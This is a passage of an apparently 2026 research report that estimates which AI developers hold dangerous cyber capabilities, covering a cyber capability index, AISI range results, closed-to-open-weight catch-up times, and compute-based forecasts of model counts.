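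A model with a cyber value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on cyber tasks as a typical model with a general value of 160. Epoch AI scales all the specialised versions of the index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so these versions cannot show whether hacking ability is growing faster than mathematical ability.

In June 2026 the cyber version drew on about fifteen sources of scores. Epoch AI included AISI's two older ranges, AISI's hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty, ExploitBench, CyberGym, and Anthropic's test on 405 financial programs that thieves had exploited on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of the sources measure how well a model writes exploits, and only one, from Microsoft, is explicitly about defence. A high cyber value is therefore weak evidence that a model can find new flaws.

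Differences in scoring rules, such as OpenAI's 16 tries at each of its ranges, matter less here than in a plain table, because each benchmark has its own difficulty and a generous rule makes a benchmark easier. They are a problem only when two models on the same benchmark are scored under different rules. Some benchmarks also contain impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 software flaws allow an attacker to run arbitrary code, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score.

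Mythos Preview led in June, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Anthropic's Mythos 5, released that month, was modestly better than Mythos Preview. OpenAI has probably taken the lead since then, judging by AISI's results on Zero Energy. Among open-weight models, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first in October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

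### Why scores on different tests rise together

A single ability number is useful because models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation between models, and for those with more than 40 scores, 81%. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the percentages somewhat overstate how well it predicts missing ones.

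Ho and colleagues also tried to use their ability estimates to predict a measure that was not part of the fit, METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They used about 60% of the models to work out how ability relates to the time horizon, and the rest to check the result. The ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for a single benchmark.

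Other researchers have looked for shared factors directly, using principal components analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. According to Ho and colleagues, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that a handful of components were enough. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that two components explained most of the variation. One was close to the general ability number. He called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

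Two models with the same general ability can have predictably different scores because of a second factor. Suppose both have C = 1 on a benchmark with D = 1, so the basic formula gives each 50%. If a coding specialism adds 0.8 to a(C − D) for one model and its absence subtracts 0.8 for the other, their expected scores become 69% and 31%. With a cutoff of 50%, only the first model's developer is a holder, even though both models have the same value on the general index.

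Real errors follow the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the single-number model predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

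*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks that are hard for AI models are trivial for people. But each extra ability is another number to estimate for every model, which is hardest for the developers with the most missing scores.

Much of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks look closely related. A monitor usually needs to compare developers at one moment, when their general abilities are much closer and specialisms account for more of the difference. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.7 were about one point apart on Epoch's general index in May. On CyScenarioBench, Muse Spark scored 0% and Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, scored 16.6%. Some of that gap is due to Opus 4.8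 being newer, but no one could have predicted it from a one-point difference on the general index.

### Tests that almost nobody passes

The method is weakest on very hard tests, which are the ones most likely to have few holders. For example, a dozen models with abilities around 1 might have tried a new cyber range. With a slope of 1.5, each model should score about 1% if the range's difficulty is 4, and about 0.2% if it is 5. With only a handful of attempts per model, almost every attempt would likely fail in either case, so the results would barely help distinguish the two difficulties. Yet a new model with an ability of 4 would be expected to score 50% if the difficulty is 4, but 18% if it is 5.

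Ho and colleagues found this problem in their own results. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and the researchers think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. Someone who relied on such estimates to count capable developers would be too slow to suspect that a second or third developer had caught up.

An expected score can also hide which tasks a model solved. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, by earning credit for the early stages of an exploit, but it never reached arbitrary code execution. A formula fitted to average scores could predict the 32% exactly and still not reliably predict whether a model reaches code execution, the stage that matters most to an attacker. Estimates should predict the result that defines a holder, wherever enough models have been scored on it.

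### A skill that the developer chose to reduce

The formula assumes that a skill rises with general ability, except where the fit includes a specialism. That assumption can fail if a developer trains a model specifically in a dangerous skill or leaves that skill out of its training.

Kimi K3's poor results on exploits may be an accidental example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects them to a US official's accusation that Moonshot trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. Fable's safeguards limit its help with hacking, so a model trained on its outputs could learn much of its general skill but less of its skill at exploits. Distillation would explain the results, but so would a shortage of security tasks in Moonshot's own training.

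Moonshot deliberately reduced its next model's ability to find and exploit flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company saw this ability rise steadily during the later stages of training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though training it on security tasks comes close to that. Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

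The company then measured the removal's effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run arbitrary code with the normal protections switched on. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

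In natural log-odds, the scale the formula uses, these scores are about 2.25 for the unfiltered version, 1.45 for the released one and −0.69 for Kimi K3. The new training had therefore added 2.94, and the removal reversed 0.80 of that, or roughly a quarter.

Even that may be too precise, because all four percentages match a test with 21 tasks, of which 19, 17, 7 and 18 were solved. If the test was that small, the removal reduced the number solved by two, which could easily be chance. The rise from 7 to 17 is much harder to explain by chance. We can be confident that Kimi K3.1 Pro is far better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, even though Moonshot tried to hold the skill back.

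This supports using a model's general ability to predict roughly how strong a dangerous capability is, at least for writing exploits. Writing exploits draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming, so a company can't remove that understanding and still sell a good coding model. This may not hold for biology, where much of the danger lies in specialist facts and laboratory methods that a developer could remove with less damage to the rest of the model.

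Predictions near a cutoff are less well supported. If the cutoff were solving 85% of Moonshot's tasks, the unfiltered version would pass and the released one would fail, though their general coding scores are presumably close. Moonshot would still count as a holder because it has the unfiltered version.

Ranking developers by coding scores would also give wrong estimates. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. Filling in the Zero Energy column from those scores would have meant rating Moonshot as more likely to have the capability, the reverse of what AISI found.

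### Recording a prediction

A predicted cell should show the probability that the developer holds the capability, with a mark that separates it from test results. This probability differs from the model's expected score. For example, the model with C = 0.5 has an expected score of 32% on the benchmark with D = 1 and a = 1.5. If the cutoff is 50%, the developer is a holder only if its model's ability at this particular task is at least 1, so the cell should show the probability of that.

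Suppose the estimate of C has a standard error of 0.25 and the errors follow a normal distribution. The model is then two standard errors short, so its chance of passing is about 2%. This calculation assumes that general ability alone determines whether a model passes. If models with equal general ability typically differ by 0.5 on this skill, the combined standard deviation is √(0.25² + 0.5²), or 0.56, and the chance rises to about 19%. An allowance of 0.5 is reasonable because, with the same slope, Moonshot's removal of security data would amount to a shift of 0.54.

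The compiler can check such probabilities by hiding known results and predicting them. Of the cells given a probability of about 20%, roughly one in five should turn out to be a 1. Hiding all of a developer's dangerous-capability results at once is a better test than hiding single cells at random, because the results that are actually missing cluster by company. A method that can guess one missing score for OpenAI from dozens of others may do badly for a developer with only four known scores.

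The method cannot estimate missing results for models that work only with DNA sequences, because these models have no scores on coding or reasoning tests. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models can get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

When developers were never tested for a capability, adding up their predicted probabilities gives a rough estimate of how many hold it. These probabilities are not good enough to exempt a particular company from monitoring. If a monitor would watch Google for network attacks only when Google has that capability, a predicted 19% chance that it does leaves the decision open, and someone should run the test. At the prices AISI reported for The Last Ones, ten attempts cost less than $1,000.

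## Measuring how long others take to catch up

A count taken from a capability table goes out of date as soon as another developer reaches the cutoff. How long the count is likely to hold depends on the catch-up time, which is the time between the first model reaching a capability level and the first model from another developer or group reaching it. Most published estimates compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, because an open-weight release makes a capability available to people whom no company can monitor.

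### Starting and stopping the clock

To measure catch-up times, a researcher picks a benchmark and fixes a series of score levels on it, usually every five percentage points. The catch-up time for each level is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that worked through problems step by step before answering, came out on 12 September 2024 and passed new levels on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed several of the same levels when it came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later.

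A strong new model often passes many levels at once. If o1-preview and R1 were the first to pass five levels on one benchmark, counting all five would give that pair five times the weight, so the researcher keeps only one level. The researcher also drops a level if an important model was never tested on it, because the recorded start or end date may be too late.

The choice of levels can greatly change the measured gap. On Epoch AI's general index, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 153.5, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scores 151.6. Among these three models, a level of 150 gives a gap of 8.4 months, from GPT-5 to Kimi K2.6. A level of 151 gives a gap of only 5.0 months, because GPT-5 falls short of it and the gap is measured from Gemini 3 Pro instead. Using many levels on many benchmarks evens out some of these jumps.

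### Looking back and looking ahead

The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 can be recorded under either model's release date. Under September 2024, it is the forward-looking gap, which measures how long that month's best closed model stayed ahead. The same figure recorded under January 2025 is the backward-looking gap, or how old a capability level was when open-weight models reached it. Anyone planning ahead would like to know the forward-looking gap for today's best closed models, but nobody can measure it until open-weight models have matched them.

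Averaging only the finished forward-looking gaps underestimates how long others take to catch up. Suppose closed models reached four new levels nine months ago. Open-weight models matched two of them, after three and five months, and have not matched the others. The two finished gaps average four months, but the other two are already nine months long and still growing, so the average for all four must be more than 6.5 months. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for trials that end while some patients are still alive, can account for unfinished gaps.

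Backward-looking gaps avoid the problem, since every gap that closes in a given month has a known length. But they tend to be longer than the distance between the newest models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, closed one gap of about ten months, but the model was less than ten months behind because it passed an old level and some more recent ones at the same time.

This effect can be large. If closed models improve steadily, and every four months a new open-weight leader comes out four months behind them, each new leader reaches thresholds that closed models passed four to eight months earlier. The average gap is six months, even though each new leader is only four months behind at release. The threshold method will therefore usually give longer gaps than pairing a new open-weight model with the closed model it most resembles.

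Luck can also lengthen the measured gap. Suppose five closed models would each average 48% on a benchmark over many runs, with a standard deviation of three points between runs. Each has about a 25% chance of scoring at least 50% in a single run, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is 77%. If testers run only one open-weight model, it will probably score below 50%, and the measured gap will keep growing even though that model is as capable as the closed ones. Most benchmarks cover more closed models than open-weight ones. Fitting one ability value to all of a model's scores, as the Epoch index does, reduces the effect of a single lucky result.

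### Public and private tests

In 2026, researchers applied the threshold method to 17 benchmarks and got about 110 usable gaps. The best open-weight models were about four to six months behind the best closed ones on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions developers can see, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

The researchers suspect that some makers of open-weight models train towards well-known tests, or fail to remove all test questions from their training data. Either would raise scores on public benchmarks more than on private ones. The researchers also think the gap may be wider on real work than on the private tests, because large closed developers have more business customers and can learn from how those customers use their models. They call this speculation, as none of the 17 benchmarks measures it.

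Some of the difference may instead come from how people run the private tests. To keep the questions secret, several testers run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data. Faults in a host's set-up can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Closed developers may also have had an advantage on four of the eight private benchmarks. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, which supplies two of them. The other two are versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which testers partly exposed to closed developers by running those developers' models on them. If that helped closed models pass levels earlier, it made the gap look longer.

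The private figure is probably still the better guide to ability, since there is an obvious reason why the public one would be too short. But the 110 gaps are spread over several years, so there are few for any one period. Some of the older scores came from the developers themselves, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the decisions about which levels to keep.

On both sets of benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets have no tests in common, so a quirk of one benchmark is unlikely to explain the pattern. But the benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, and none was designed to measure a dangerous capability.

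### The gap in cyber skills

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattack. It tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both candidates for the leading open-weight model when they were released, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results. The main test had 70 narrow tasks: 18 suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task.

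GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, a gap of about four months. V4-Pro, from April, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, a gap of about five months. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, rated V4-Pro lower, somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so by that rating the gap could be anywhere from five to eight and a half months.

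AISI had used 70 of its 96 tasks to compare the results with older ones. It also ran all 96 with a budget of 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the budget for a single attempt in the main test. The closest closed models were the same, so the result does not seem to depend on the smaller budget.

The open-weight models did worse on long attacks. Over ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long task. If it had trouble sustaining the task, training on long tasks might close the gap without extra security training.

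AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on these two kinds of test. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber when it came out. V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models at hacking. So four to seven months is how long the first open-weight developer took to catch up, and a second could take longer.

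AISI's internal tests had found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The gap in cyber skills has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one depends mostly on a single model. A narrowing cyber gap is consistent with the widening gap on the 17 general benchmarks, because hacking ability and general ability can spread at different speeds. AISI's earlier trends report, which used outside data on general performance, had put the gap at four to eight months and described it as narrowing over two years.

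AISI listed several limits. It had not tuned its set-up to the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. It tested only cyber skills, and it had many narrow tasks but few ranges. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the much larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The gap is smaller in practice than these comparisons suggest because V4-Pro is much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, but an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

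### Why Epoch AI's estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier in general capabilities by about three months in October 2025 and by four months in May 2026. The May figure is an average since January, a period in which those models trailed by eight points on the general index. The gap is longer for cyber skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on the cyber version of the index, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

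One likely reason for the gap is that distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, passes on less hacking skill than general skill, as The Decoder suggested about Kimi K3. No one has shown how much this contributes.

The timing of the two estimates also matters, because the general figure is an average for the first five months of 2026, while the cyber figure describes one model in October, after the closed frontier had jumped. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 had a cyber value of 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 reached 162 and Mythos Preview reached 165. GLM-5.3's value of 160 falls between the March and April values.

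The best closed models improved so quickly that spring that a small error in GLM-5.3's score would hardly change the estimated lag in months. A score of 158 or 161 would still fall between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out seven weeks apart. The estimate would be much less certain if GLM-5.3 had matched closed models from a half-year in which they barely improved. Epoch AI warns that some cyber scores come from only a few tests, so a larger error is possible.

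The four-month average also doesn't apply to every general skill. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. A gap measured on a particular dangerous capability is a better guide to that capability than the general average, even if it covers fewer models.

### Network attack in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, on 7 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and a week later AISI reported that it had also completed the range, as Axios noted. OpenAI was therefore 16 days behind if measured by GPT-5.5's release, and about three weeks behind if measured by the publication of its test result.

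Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July. If the single full solve that UK AISI and CAISI recorded on The Last Ones is enough to count, an open-weight developer had caught up with Mythos Preview in 3.3 months. Measured by average steps, the lag was longer, because Kimi K3's average of 17 was about the same as that of Opus 4.6, which was 5.3 months older. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, so by that standard Moonshot had not yet caught up.

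Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported overall ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models. The difference in scores does not show how many months Kimi K3 was behind. Working that out would require knowing when a closed model first scored 32%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model ranked above GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, seven weeks after OpenAI released Astra. The two models were much further apart on network attack. In December AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new ranges.

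The first range, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. The route through it has 23 steps. Faisal (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that Kimi reached step 20 on average and completed the range in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 reached step 19 on average and completed it in two of ten. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no login details and can reach only a vulnerable website. Kimi completed this version once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never completed it, but got as far as step 21. AISI acknowledged that so few attempts could miss modest differences between the models, and it did not compare their skill at writing exploits.

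Neither model completed the third range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the twelfth. Chance cannot explain the difference between 12 failures, which are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and 12 successes, which imply a rate of at least 74%. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so these results do not show what the public versions would do.

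These results give a different gap for each level:

| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 16 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | Kimi K3, 16 July | 5.3 months |
| The Last Ones, at least one full solve | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Kimi K3, 16 July | 3.3 months |
| Doing Life, at least one full solve | Mythos 5, June, or an earlier model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October | 4.5 months or more |
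| Zero Energy, at least one full solve | GPT-6 Astra, 4 September | None by 8 December | More than 3 months |

The Doing Life gap might be longer than 4.5 months because Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview could also have completed the range, the gap should be measured from 7 April and would be 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills in general.

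The end date is also debatable. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 and 12 days after their respective releases, and until then it could still have withdrawn the models. A count of holders should use the date Moonshot gained the capability, which is no later than the model's first release. A measure of when anyone can use the model without supervision should use the date the weights were published. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had also deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so its own unfiltered version may have been better at hacking than the one AISI tested.

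### Closed rivals and open-weight followers

OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview in sixteen days, because developing a leading model takes many months. The two companies must have been working towards the same level of capability at the same time, and the gap depended largely on when each chose to release its model. A short gap between rivals with closed models therefore suggests that the second company already had the capability, or nearly did, when the first announced its model.

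Closed rivals do not all catch up at the same time, however. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from October, scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, three points behind the leaders. Epoch AI described this as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. A catch-up time for "closed developers" usually means the time the fastest of them takes, so it does not show when a third or fourth will catch up. Forecasting how many developers will hold a capability would require timing each one separately.

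Like a closed developer, an open-weight developer that catches up adds only one holder at first. But other companies can then download the model and train it further, and some of them may become holders without building a comparable model from scratch. The number of people who can use the capability may grow even faster. Averaging the catch-up times of closed and open-weight developers together would hide this difference. On The Last Ones, a second developer caught up after 16 days, while the first open-weight developer took more than three months, by which time several closed models had completed the range.

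The time until a second closed developer succeeds at Zero Energy is unknown, because AISI had not yet tested the newest models from OpenAI's closed rivals. There is a rough forecast for open-weight models. Martin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. Adding the lag of four to seven months reported by AISI to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives early January to early April, and using the ten months at the top of AISI's 2025 range gives early July. The later dates seem more likely for a task like Zero Energy, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on narrow tasks.

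## What computing power, staff and usage data show

Catch-up times show how quickly a rival matched a capability, but not which developer will do so next. Computing power, staff and usage data provide some evidence about that, even for companies whose models nobody has tested. A developer needs chips and researchers to train a model, and customers' later use of the model leaves records. This evidence can't replace testing, but it can suggest which developers to test first.

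### How a capability gets cheaper

Training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, because chips do more work per dollar and researchers find methods that need less computing. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as it gets cheaper. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders can develop capabilities that nobody had before.

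Suppose a capability costs 100 units of computing today and the cost halves every year. A developer with a budget of B can afford it after

t = log₂(100 / B) years

A developer with a budget of 100 has the capability immediately, one with 30 gets it after about 1.7 years, and one with 10 after about 3.3 years. The number of developers with the capability rises from one to three even though no budget has grown. The largest developer still has ten times the budget of the smallest, and by then it can train a model that would have required a budget of 1,000 at the start.

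Actual costs have probably fallen faster than this. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing and better algorithms make each unit of computing 2.8 times as effective. Together, these gains would cut costs by a factor of about 3.9 a year and shorten the two waits to about 11 and 20 months.

The largest budgets are also growing. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the largest budget in the example tripled every year while the others stayed the same, the largest developer could spend about 385 times as much as the smallest by the time the smallest reached the capability.

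Pilz and his co-authors assume that every developer learns of better methods at the same time and can use only models it trained itself. Secret methods would slow followers down, while distillation and published weights would speed them up. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber allows a rough check of these assumptions. With costs falling 3.9-fold a year, a developer that far behind would have a budget only 1.6 to 2.2 times smaller than the leader's. The Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models probably have a larger disadvantage in computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If so, they are catching up faster than would be expected from their computing power alone.

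Some dangerous capabilities may take little computing power even when they are first developed. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train. According to Pilz and colleagues, that was about a thousandth of what OpenAI needed for GPT-3 in the same year. For biological tools on this scale, one can infer almost nothing from a developer's budget about whether it has the capability.

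### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
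| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) infers companies' computing power from electricity capacity, spending and data on large data centres, because companies rarely disclose which chips they use. The estimates for Google and Meta have wide uncertainty ranges because outsiders can't see how much of each parent company's hardware goes to its AI laboratory. The estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers.

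Lists of chip owners would be a misleading guide to which developers hold dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. The rental market also makes it hard to tell who could build a dangerous capability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. Others were using much of the rest, but a company with enough money could rent some of it.

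Developers also use only part of their total computing power to train new models. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Even so, a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. At least the top three developers in the table, and perhaps Meta, therefore had far more computing power than they needed to repeat what only OpenAI could do in early 2023.

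Among developers this large, computing power is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind probably had more computing power than Anthropic, yet its Gemini 3 Pro did far worse than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the long cyberattacks in CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5 is about seven months newer, which accounts for some of the gap, but Google was also behind on general ability for most of 2026.

A developer short of chips can still have a dangerous capability. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, built working exploits for six versions of Firefox by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. The exploits cost about $1,000 per version.

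### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators use training computation as a stand-in for capability because they can set the threshold before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above this threshold, mostly released by mid-2025, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Twelve developers made the 33 models, including 19 made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

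That list would be a poor substitute for a column of the capability table. It includes the oil company Aramco and the start-up Inflection but not DeepSeek, whose R1 soon reached several of the same levels as OpenAI's o1-preview. Some developers use a lot of computing power without producing a leading model, while others come close to the frontier with much less.

Many of the figures also depend on test scores. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated a model's training computation from its benchmark results. For models with known figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method therefore overstates how many chips an efficient developer has. Treating these estimates as additional evidence alongside the benchmark scores counts the same evidence twice.

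*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed thresholds of training compute. It projects the world's total AI computing power, assigns part of it to training, and divides that part among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, it forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, up from about 30 in April 2025, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, up from about two.

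Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between those dates would give somewhat over 100 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch AI's other scenarios for the start of 2027 give about 10 to about 80 models, so even a forecast less than two years ahead was very uncertain.

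Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, counting only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast then stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The two thresholds correspond to the two effects of cheaper training. More and more models pass a fixed threshold because of the access effect, while the performance effect keeps moving the frontier out of reach of most developers.

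These figures count models rather than developers, so a company that trains five large models is counted five times. The forecast comes closest to counting developers in its assumption about how much of the computing used to train a year's released models goes to the largest training run. If that share is 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale. If it is 5%, up to 20 can, provided each trains only one such model. Historical shares have mostly been between 10% and 50%, which would put the maximum between two and ten developers.

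A developer can also get a frontier capability without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and using more computing power each time the model answers. The EU threshold covers only training, so it excludes the last of these. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biological model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Act lets the European Commission designate such a model based on its capabilities, but somebody first has to notice the model and assess what it can do.

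### Whether small budgets catch up in the end

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that developers with small fixed budgets, whose models they call "meek", will eventually come close to the frontier. Their starting point is loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls with training computation C according to

L(C) = L₀ + A · C^(−α)

where L₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes. They take α to be 0.155, so each further doubling of C removes less error than the one before.

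Suppose two developers start with the same budget, and one keeps it at $1,000 while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. With cheaper chips and better algorithms, the effective computing of the first grows about 3.9-fold a year and that of the second about 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss, as a fraction of the removable error at the start, is

gap(t) = 3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

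The gap peaks at about 24% after 3.3 years, then shrinks to about 10% after ten years and 1.4% after twenty. The big spender is always ahead, but eventually both models are so close to the limit that the difference hardly matters.

The evidence so far is mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best in a fixed price range, the gap narrowed, but when they compared models by size, it seemed to stay constant or even grow. They also doubt that the argument holds for models trained by trial and error or on data they generate themselves, because these models are no longer approaching the fixed limit of predicting human text. Much of the recent improvement in coding and hacking comes from such training.

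*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a reply by a team that includes all three of the earlier researchers, shows that the answer depends on the performance measure. The gap must eventually close if the measure has a maximum, as a percentage score does. Without a maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows extremely slowly with computing power C, more slowly than log(log C).

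For example, suppose an attack consists of independent steps and fails if the model fails at any one of them. A cheap model fails 1% of steps and an expensive one 0.1%. Some years later, both rates have fallen tenfold, to 0.1% and 0.01%.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 32-step attack, now | 72% | 97% | 24 points |
| Success on a 32-step attack, later | 97% | 99.7% | 3 points |
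| Longest attack with a 50% chance of success, now | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Longest attack with a 50% chance of success, later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

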